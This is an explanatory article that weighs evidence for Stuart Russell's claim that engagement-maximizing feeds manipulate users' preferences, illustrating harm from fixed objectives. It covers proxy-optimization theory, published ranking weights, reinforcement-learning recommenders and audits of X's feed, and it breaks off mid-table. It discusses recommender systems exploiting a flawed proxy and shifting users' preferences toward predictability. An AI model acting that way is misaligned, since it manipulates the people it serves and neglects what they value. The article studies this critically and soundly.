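# Engagement-maximizing recommender systems as evidence that fixed objectives cause harm

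## What is the claim about engagement algorithms and human preferences?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees. Recommender systems produce YouTube's list of videos to watch next and TikTok's main feed. Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) describes these systems as rules that "predict what you will engage with". Engagement means recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A person who stops scrolling for forty seconds to watch someone restore a knife has engaged with the clip, even if they would call it a waste of time.

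Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has argued since 2019 that social media feeds already show what happens when a capable machine pursues the wrong objective. In its strongest form, the argument is that the algorithms raise engagement by changing what people want. The objection is to what the software maximizes, not to recommendations themselves, which many people welcome. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (2026), says he likes recommendation algorithms and is grateful when one finds him a new book on constitutional law.

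### Russell's argument

The best-known version of the claim is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it shows, does better by changing users' preferences to make them more predictable than by learning what they like and showing them more of it. More predictable users click more reliably on what the system can offer them. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm can have this effect without a political aim or much intelligence. In the passage, as quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, Russell says that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" and that they have influence because they reach billions of people.

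To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a moderate clicks on 30% of the best political items the system can find for them, and a committed partisan clicks on 60%. Suppose showing the moderate fifty more partisan items, which they click on only 20% of the time, would turn them into a partisan. The system loses five clicks during the conversion, then gains three extra clicks for every ten items, so it recovers the loss after about seventeen. An algorithm that adds up clicks over months would make this trade, but one that counts only the next click would not. ("Predictable" is a slightly loose word for this, because a user who predictably ignores everything generates no clicks. The platform benefits from a user for whom the system can always find something that works.) The example works only if a feed can change people's tastes, the change requires losing few clicks, and the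 software looks far enough ahead to benefit. There are serious doubts about whether deployed systems meet those conditions.

Russell says the effects of this process include the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he acknowledges that some humans helped. He bases this claim on reasoning about incentives rather than on data about users.

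His later versions keep the mechanism but vary widely in confidence. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, as the New Statesman reports them, he said the algorithms hold more power over what people take in "than any dictator in human history". In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), an interviewer asked him whether algorithms are destroying society. He replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies hold the relevant data. He still said that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people, but added "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization.

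Russell explains his grounds most fully in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee. He says that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders manipulate users through a long process of behavior change, and he cites one simulation paper that he wrote with Micah Carroll and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). He appeals to common sense for the further step, that extreme users are more predictable and that polarization should therefore rise. In a later statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, he drops the qualifications and lists, among the risks that existing systems pose, recommenders that gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content.

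By Russell's own account, the evidence for the claim about engagement algorithms and human preferences, as of 2023, consisted of models and plausibility. The claim may still be true, but repeating it more firmly adds no evidence.

### The argument about fixed objectives

Russell cares about feeds largely because he takes them to illustrate the problem with fixed objectives. A fixed objective is a measure of success that designers give a machine in advance and that the machine treats as complete and correct. When a person asks a colleague to fetch a coffee, both understand that other things matter too, but a machine whose whole objective is coffee lacks that background knowledge. Russell's larger example in the World Economic Forum interview is a system told to fix the acidity of the oceans, which does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The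 designer can add oxygen to the objective, then fish, then seaweed, but can never be sure the list is complete.

Russell (2014) gave the general form of the claim in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

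Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this into a theorem and used content recommendation as their worked example. They give a platform's designer four things to care about: advertising revenue (*A*), quality of engagement (*B*), diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). Total value is the sum

*U* = *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*,

and because attention and screen space are limited, the four must satisfy

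*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer gives the machine a proxy, *A* + *B*. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, as an exam mark does for what a pupil has learned.

Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero and that the feed begins with *A* and *B* at 1 and *C* and *D* at 7. These starting values are only an illustration, but they produce the pattern Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

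| Stage | *A*, *B* (each) | *C*, *D* (each) | Proxy *A* + *B* | True value *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer helps the community, because revenue and engagement quality are low and take few resources to raise. But it keeps going, and by the end the proxy is at seven times its starting value and the community is worse off than before the optimizer was switched on. In general, if the optimization settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts, and score higher. If the minimums are low enough, the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided (roughly) that no attribute can go to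 infinity while total value holds up.

The argument depends mostly on the assumptions that everything people value competes for the same limited resource and that the proxy stays fixed while the machine fully optimizes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can end up better off by revising the proxy at intervals.

The model also leaves out changes in preferences. The function *U* stays the same throughout, and the damage comes entirely from neglect. The general critique of fixed objectives could therefore be right about social media even if no feed has ever altered anyone's tastes. Russell adds his claim about preferences to this critique by treating the user's mind as one more variable that the objective leaves free.

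Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by modifying the objective. They then prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe once the machine is capable enough, while simple or random behavior is safe. On that account, the danger comes from extraordinary competence. Feed algorithms, which Russell himself calls not particularly intelligent, would at most be a case of moderate damage from modest optimization at enormous scale. They could still show that real designers choose poor proxies and keep them, but that would not demonstrate that a more capable machine will cause a catastrophe.

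Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about its objective and learns what people want from their behavior. Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, concedes that human preferences are plastic and that such a machine might gradually mold them in ways that make them easier to satisfy. The World Economic Forum interview makes the broader claim that changing preferences is a failure mode of any AI system that tries to satisfy them. If the machine Russell proposes could also manipulate preferences, then evidence that a feed manipulates them would not by itself show that fixing the objective was the mistake.

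### Five steps

The claim contains at least five assertions, and it is easier to test them separately. Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

1. Feeds maximize engagement. Ranking formulas, published code or internal documents would support this if predicted clicks, replies and watch time carry most of the weight. It would count against the step if other goals, such as survey answers or quality ratings, had enough weight to change what people see.

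2. Engagement departs from what users value. This compares two kinds of preference. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does, such as buying crisps every evening. A stated preference is one the person reports when asked, such as wanting to eat better. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) observes that the industry has largely dropped users' own ratings because they predict behavior less well, which is a good reason only if behavior is the thing to predict. The step gains support if users consistently rate the posts that engagement ranking picks below the posts they would otherwise have seen. It loses support if the two lists mostly agree. Stated preferences are not beyond suspicion either, since people like to say they want documentaries.

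3. The departure harms users. Finding some posts annoying is not yet harm. The evidence that counts is a difference in how people fare, for instance in happiness, knowledge or hostility to opponents, between those who use an engagement-ranked feed and comparable people who don't. A precise estimate close to zero would count against the step. A vague one would not count much either way.

4. Part of the harm comes through preference shift, a change in what a user wants as distinct from a change in what the user is shown or knows. Someone who watches more cookery videos because the feed offers more of them has a different menu and possibly the same appetite. The natural test is to put everyone back on the same menu afterwards and see whether the choices still differ. Russell's version needs more than that, since the shift should run toward predictability and should arise because it raises later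 engagement.

5. The fixed objective is the cause. The best support would be a platform that changed its objective, kept its users and its business as they were, and saw the harm fall. If the harm persisted on a feed with no engagement objective at all, that would point elsewhere, perhaps to the interplay of design and user behavior that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* emphasizes, or to the companies that choose the objective and decline to change it.

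The third step could be true and the fourth false, since a feed might harm people by wasting their evenings without changing their tastes. It might also change their tastes harmlessly.

Under that second possibility, someone who measures a shift in preferences must still judge whether it was bad. Russell accepts this. He says in the World Economic Forum interview that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences, as does a university education, while cults and brainwashing do it in ways most people condemn. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) goes further and argues against preventing recommenders from changing preferences, since in many situations users consent to it. By Sunstein's preferred definition, an influence is manipulative if it fails to respect people's capacity for "reflective and deliberative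 choice", so the judgment would depend on how the change came about. Asking people afterwards whether they mind is less useful because, as Russell points out, users whose views have moved to an extreme tend to think that they were deluded before.

### Why experiments matter

The third and fourth steps are causal claims, and correlations are poor evidence of causation. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of a platform are angrier about politics than light users. The feed may have made them angrier, but angry people may also seek out the feed, or an election campaign may have increased both anger and scrolling. Researchers can adjust for traits such as age and education, but only if they have measured them.

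A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning feeds at random. Half the participants might keep the engagement-ranked feed while the other half get a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. The assignment doesn't depend on anyone's temper or politics, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference.

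Such work often uses two measures. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. A voter who rates their own party at 80 degrees on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" and the rival party at 20 has a gap of 60. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of an outcome across people, and researchers express effects in SDs to compare outcomes measured on different scales. Men's heights in a rich country have an SD of about 7 centimeters, so an effect of 0.1 SD on height would be 7 millimeters. That difference would be too small to notice in one person, but it might matter as an average over a hundred million people.

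Russell's side has long asked for this kind of evidence. *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), from CHAI, the Berkeley center where Russell works, summarizes a proposal for digital clinical trials of feed algorithms before release. In his 2023 testimony, Russell said that the companies' secrecy made large-scale experiments impossible. Some such experiments now exist, and much of the disagreement is about how to interpret them.

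An experiment that runs for a few weeks cannot detect a change that takes years. The participants also live among friends, journalists and politicians who still use the old feed, so any harm that works through society as a whole will affect both groups and won't appear as a difference between them. A null result therefore limits the claim but does not refute it. A positive result shows that the feed had an effect, but not whether it did so by changing preferences or whether a different objective would have prevented it.

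## What do social media and video feeds actually maximize?

Most large feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do with each one. Machine learning makes the predictions, and people choose the weights. Whether feeds maximize engagement, the first step of the claim, therefore depends largely on which actions carry weight and how engineers revise that list of actions.

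### How a feed picks a post

The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to describe because the company has published much of its code. *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the documentation for the 2026 version from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, describes a process that is roughly the same on most platforms.

Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too long, so the software first quickly narrows the pool to a set of candidates, typically a few hundred posts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's guide to these systems. X draws its candidates from the accounts a user follows and from a machine-learned search of everyone else's posts.

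A slower model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on each candidate. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. According to the newsletter Explained Without Fluff, the actions include stopping to read, replying, sharing and clicking on the author's profile, as well as muting, blocking and pressing "not interested". The ranking software just looks for patterns in past behavior, basing its estimates on how similar people treated similar posts. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but the Knight guide says that behavioral expertise helps mainly with app design.

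Next, the software turns the probabilities into one score per post:

score = *w*₁*P*(action 1) + *w*₂*P*(action 2) + …

Each *P* is the estimated probability of an action, and each *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

| Post | *P*(like) | *P*(reply) | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | Score if both count 1 |
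|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

B wins under the first set of weights and A under the second, although the user, the posts and all four predictions are the same. The two posts tie when a reply is worth exactly two likes, so an engineer who moves that weight from 1 to 3 changes which post this person sees first. (The percentages are generous. On most platforms people engage with less than 1% of what the software recommends, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%.)

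Finally, the software filters and mixes the posts. Sorting by score alone would fill the screen with one or two authors, because posts from people a user often engages with tend to score high. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, removes posts that fail its safety checks, trims duplicate branches of the same conversation, and then inserts ads. Rules like these can take up more of a platform's code than the weighted sum does, but the sum still largely determines which posts appear.

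### What the platforms have disclosed

Twitter first published its ranking code on March 31, 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted and incomplete, but found nothing to suggest that the code was fake. The code didn't include the most informative part, the list of weights. Engineers change the weights so often that Twitter kept them in a separate file, which it had to publish separately. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* says no major platform had released its engagement formula before. Twitter had already updated the file by the time that article appeared.

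*X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, lists two of the weights in the 2023 formula as +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with and roughly −369 for a report. A 1% chance of a report therefore canceled out nearly a 5% chance of that kind of reply. So the formula already included a stiff penalty for annoying people, at least when they were annoyed enough to report the post.

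Some of the rules did not depend on the user's reaction. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions of the code also revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements favoring Republican posts over Democratic ones.

X released the code of a rebuilt system on January 20, 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised a new release every four weeks. According to the documentation, X has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. That change applies to how the model makes its predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them. Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* points out that X left the exact weights out of the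 release. Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it looks. An update on May 15, 2026 added a version of the ranking model that outsiders can run, but the live system may differ from it.

X's 2023 formula apparently gave no weight to dwelling, which means pausing over a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this, because rewarding pauses amplifies trashy content that people stare at but would never share. The 2026 version does predict whether the user will stop and read, but without the weights, nobody outside X can tell how much a pause counts.

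YouTube has changed its objective more openly. Until 2012 it optimized for click-through rate, and sexualized clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time, which counts an unclicked video as zero minutes. If a video has a 20% chance of a click and viewers who click watch for one minute on average, it scores 0.2 minutes. A video with a 5% chance of a click that those viewers watch for ten minutes on average scores 0.5 minutes, so it ranks higher.

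YouTube says it has since added surveys that ask viewers how satisfied they were with a video, and that it uses the answers in its recommendations. It hasn't published how much weight it gives to predicted survey answers relative to predicted viewing time. In a 2016 passage that the Knight First Amendment Institute quotes, YouTube researchers explained that they trained their model on completed views, even though they had surveys and thumbs-up buttons, because there was orders of magnitude more viewing data.

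Less is known about TikTok. Its documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong signal, which may be why clips of under 15 seconds stayed dominant after TikTok lifted its length limit. For Facebook, the most precise evidence comes from internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In 2010 Facebook's engineers wrote the whole formula by hand. An item's priority was the user's affinity with the poster, times a weight for the type of item, divided by the item's age. The 2018 formula, which Facebook built around "meaningful social interactions", applies hand-set weights to machine-learned probabilities, as in the example of posts A and B. It also multiplies the result by affinity, which favors friends over brands even when this reduces immediate engagement somewhat.

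The first step of the claim therefore holds for the core of these systems. The evidence is strongest for Twitter in 2023 and weakest for TikTok, where it is mostly inference. But "engagement" covers objectives that can conflict, as posts A and B illustrate, so a finding about a feed that rewards replies may not apply to one that rewards viewing time.

### Myopic and long-horizon systems

A ranker that scores each post by the user's likely next action is myopic: it chooses every item for its immediate expected engagement. X's published code fits this description. Russell's argument needs a system that would give up some clicks now for more clicks later. Such a long-horizon system usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions lead to the most reward over time. It maximizes the sum

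*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0, only the next step counts and the system is myopic. With *γ* at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of an immediate one, and a reward fifty steps away for about half of 1%. Raising *γ* to 0.99 lifts that last figure to about 61%.

Optimizing for future watch time can be harmless. Suppose one clip holds a viewer for ten minutes before they leave, while the first episode of a series holds them for six minutes and leads to nine more minutes of viewing. A myopic system shows the clip and a long-horizon system shows the episode, but neither changes the viewer's tastes.

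The clearest documented deployment of reinforcement learning is at Facebook, where it controlled notifications rather than the feed. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explain in *Horizon* that Facebook used to filter push notifications with a weighted sum of predictions, which missed effects that appear long after the decision to send. The replacement treats each person's stream of candidate notifications as a sequence of choices between sending and dropping. It is rewarded for the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification sent. It estimates the long-run value of each choice, *Q*(send) and *Q*(drop), from past data, and sends the notification when *Q*(send) exceeds *Q*(drop) by a large enough margin.

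Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity, and Facebook replaced the older system for certain types of notification. A related system for Facebook page administrators learned from several weeks of data and could identify those who would stay active in the long term if Facebook kept notifying them. So at least one company has trained software to raise people's activity over weeks. But this software could only send or withhold notifications. It couldn't select political posts or videos to influence people's tastes.

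YouTube has used reinforcement learning to help choose recommendations. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production system that picks from millions of videos and is rewarded for engagement over the following four to ten hours. If a change in a user's taste took a month to increase engagement, that increase would fall outside the window, so the system would not be rewarded for the change unless each small step toward it also increased engagement within hours. The system was also only one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw any of them.

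A shortcut in training further limits how well the system accounts for the later effects of its recommendations. The system can't experiment freely on users, so it learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed them. To correct for this, the engineers give a logged choice more weight if the new system is more likely to make it than the old one was. A full correction would also account for the new system's different later choices and for how often it would bring users into each situation. Chen and colleagues leave out both adjustments because they make the estimates too noisy. In effect, the system is trained to value a video by what viewers went on to do under the old recommenders.

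This limit is a problem for Russell's mechanism. The logs would show a benefit from turning moderates into partisans only if the old recommenders already served partisans well. Continuous retraining weakens the limit, since the system's own choices soon enter the logs. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also tries to relax it by correcting for several successive choices when training a recommender on the return from a whole session.

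The gains measured in the YouTube paper came from making better use of the logs and choosing a better set of videos to nominate. The paper doesn't show that looking ahead caused them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, notes that Chen and colleagues never compared different discount factors, and that their simulations assume recommendations don't change the user.

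*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a more direct comparison. For three weeks, the researchers gave a small fraction of YouTube's users recommendations from a long-horizon model. The control was a highly optimized production model that maximized immediate engagement. Users of the long-horizon model consistently spent more time engaged per session, and the difference was statistically significant. So looking ahead can raise engagement on a real platform, though the increase could come entirely from harmless cases like the series. The experiment also shows that YouTube still had a myopic model in production when another part of the site was already using reinforcement learning.

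Rawat finds that field applications of reinforcement learning are rare and that few are adequately documented. One, at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, looks ahead over the commercial life of a new product but doesn't model the shopper's future. On the public record, recommender software is mostly myopic, with some components that look hours ahead. However, the best evidence for Facebook and YouTube dates from 2018 and 2019, and either company may now use systems that look much further ahead.

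### Who changes the objective

Engineers constantly revise the weights, mainly through A/B tests, so it is odd to call the objective fixed. An engineer who wants to raise the weight on replies tries the new version on a random sample of users. Days or weeks later, the company compares those users with everyone else on a few headline measures, such as watch time or the number of people who open the app each day. If the new version does better, the company adopts it and tests the next proposal against it.

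The software picks posts by their weighted sums. People add a second layer of optimization when they choose among versions of that software by headline measures.

The YouTube experiments are an example of the outer loop. Chen and colleagues state their goal as users' long-term satisfaction, but they judge changes mainly by watch time. One change left watch time roughly unchanged and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, which they took as a sign that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". The next change raised watch time by 0.85% but lowered the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. They counted that as an improvement too, and it became the production model. They didn't ask viewers about their enjoyment in either test, and if watching more videos means more enjoyment, the drop in the second test should have made them somewhat doubtful that the change was an improvement.

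Facebook built its reinforcement-learning software to make objectives easy to change. As Gauci and colleagues describe it, the software calculates the reward as a weighted sum of recorded measures, using weights that an engineer supplies at training time. A team can therefore try a different objective by changing the weights, without rebuilding its data, even for a system that optimizes for long-term results.

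Companies also change the weights for reasons other than growth. After Facebook found that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation, it cut the weight on reshares, once 30 times the weight on a like, to 1.5 times. But when a model that demoted posts users considered "bad for the world" also reduced how often people opened the app, Facebook deployed a weaker version. In these two cases, at least, Facebook was more willing to change the weights than the headline measure.

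Each version of the software has a fixed objective in Russell's sense, because it has no way to correct the weighted sum itself, though people can correct it between versions. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the proxy at intervals can leave people better off, but only because the revisions follow what people value. If a company accepts only revisions that raise watch time, retuning will make the system better at raising watch time, regardless of its other effects.

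The outer loop can also select for long-term effects on users, even when the ranker itself is myopic. Suppose a company compares two myopic versions by how many users still open the app a month later. It keeps the version that brings more people back, which may do so partly by changing what they like. This search method is crude, since engineers can choose only among the versions they built, and the result is an average over everyone in the test. Still, showing that a ranker is myopic doesn't rule out selection for lasting effects elsewhere in the company.

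In practice, the tests rarely run for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that platforms usually can't wait six months for a result, and that without a test they can't tell which of the many changes made in that time drove users away. Facebook ran an unusually long test on notifications. Sending more of them raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so a short test would have favored the wrong policy even by Facebook's own measure. A test of any length could miss harms that affect society as a whole, since people who quit over them may leave the test and control groups at about the same rate.

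## Does what people click on match what they value?

A formula that counts replies treats a furious reply the same as a delighted one. That hardly matters if people mostly engage with posts they value, because maximizing engagement would then give them roughly what they would choose for themselves. The second step of Russell's claim is that what people engage with differs from what they value. The most direct evidence comes from two studies of Twitter, now X, that compared the feed with what users said they wanted or cared about.

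### Asking users about each tweet

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking with 806 American users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking picked for them and covered the page so they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

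They then shuffled the two sets together and asked readers how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the reader now felt about each side.

The last question about each tweet matters because a comparison with the chronological feed can't show on its own whether clicks match what people value. If the ranking shows someone angrier tweets, it may be exploiting a reflex to click on them. Or the person may like their angriest friends best and have no way to tell Twitter except by clicking.

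| Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Author's hostility to the other side | not asked | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling toward the other side | not asked | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

So the ranking amplified anger and hostility beyond what people had chosen by following certain accounts. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would still feel happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings on whether people come back. Readers did report more happiness, but they also reported more anger and more of the other two emotions measured.

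The bottom row of the table is the most direct evidence on the second step, and it is mixed. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, but they rated its political picks below the political tweets they would otherwise have seen. Neither difference is large. Answers ran from −1 for "no" to 1 for "yes", so their SD can't exceed 1, and the political gap of 0.18 SD is at most 0.18 points, equivalent to moving 18 of every 100 political tweets from "yes" to "indifferent". Still, Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so a company looking only at behavior would see no problem with its political picks.

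The participants were younger than Twitter users generally, and more of them were Democrats. The audit also captured a single moment, and people's reactions straight after reading a tweet may not last. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because users follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors learn to write what it promotes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) disclose in the preprint that CHAI, Russell's center, funded the work. However, the overall preference for the algorithm's picks does little to support his argument.

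Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had rated, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and they left readers happier.

The drawback is that giving readers what they asked for made the feed calmer mainly by showing them less from their opponents. The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. It also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement ranking.

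This may be partly because the pool of tweets was small. The engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to show. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. But the tiebreaker adds a goal chosen by the designers, since users had rated the tied tweets equally.

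Asking about tweets one at a time may also contribute to the drawback. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their feeds as a whole and weighed the balance and diversity of perspectives. A person could turn down each tweet from an opponent when asked about it alone and still want some in their feed.

### Values and replies on X

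*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's feed with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and a language model labeled the values expressed in their feeds' posts. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

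The study measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a person's own ordering of the values is the same as the ordering in the posts, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Match with users' own stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
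| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that reflect their values, but when the ranking chose among posts from those accounts, it slightly favored posts that went against those values, with an average match of −0.15. Users had noticed some of this, with Democrats rating the algorithm's match to their values lower than Republicans rated theirs, but both groups overestimated it. In a second, preregistered study, the match was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence of misalignment therefore looks fairly solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

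Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the system to show people posts they dislike. People like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, yet the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 1% chance of provoking a reply outranks one with a 25% chance of a like. A Democrat who argues with posts they dislike would then lead the system to show them more such posts, which would draw more replies.

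The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on individual engagement consist of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% were replies, the finding about replies depends on about 65 replies. The published weights were also more than a year old when the researchers collected the feeds, and X changes its weights often. The study was observational, so nobody varied the weight on replies to measure the effect, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

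At least part of the party gap also has a simpler explanation. The ranking amplified posts about rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others, so the feed will suit people who put tradition first, regardless of which posts people reply to. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X might have more right-wing content or that Democrats might engage more with posts they disagree with, and declined to speculate further.

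Some coverage went beyond the data. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. But in the paper, likes and reposts, which made up about 93% of the engagement the researchers counted, correlate positively with agreement. If the explanation is right, the trouble comes from a rare action that X weighted heavily.

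X may have changed this since. On August 18, 2026, Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, posted that the claim that X favors replies "is no longer true". By his account, X knew that angry replies were spreading ragebait, so in July it boosted the reply predictor fifteenfold for posts by friends, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports an independent check of that figure, and Engadget's writer said their own feed suggested otherwise. Even so, Bier's post supports the researchers' suspicion about replies and suggests that engineers could reduce the problem while still optimizing for engagement.

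A different experiment let users of X set the values they wanted their feeds to express, then re-ranked the posts in their feeds accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. A lack of correlation is weaker than a conflict, because two unrelated orders will often agree by chance. Like the survey of values, the experiment is also limited because a person's values are an imperfect guide to what they want to read. For example, someone who cares deeply about the environment may well want to see a post by a politician who doesn't.

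On X, what users engage with differs from what they say they value, most clearly in politics. It is unclear how far this extends to TikTok or YouTube, because those feeds give much more weight to watching, and people don't usually watch long videos in order to argue with them.

### Two selves, one user

Watching what users do can mislead a platform in another way. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. The host can't tell which just from how much the guest ate.

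In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and it reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

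- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user could have gained in the same time by doing something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants to continue.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, it gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user stays only as long as each item keeps hooking the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs the user *W*. Therefore

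expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

expected worth = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected worth is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its content more compulsive but no better.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Items per visit | Worth of the visit |
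|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
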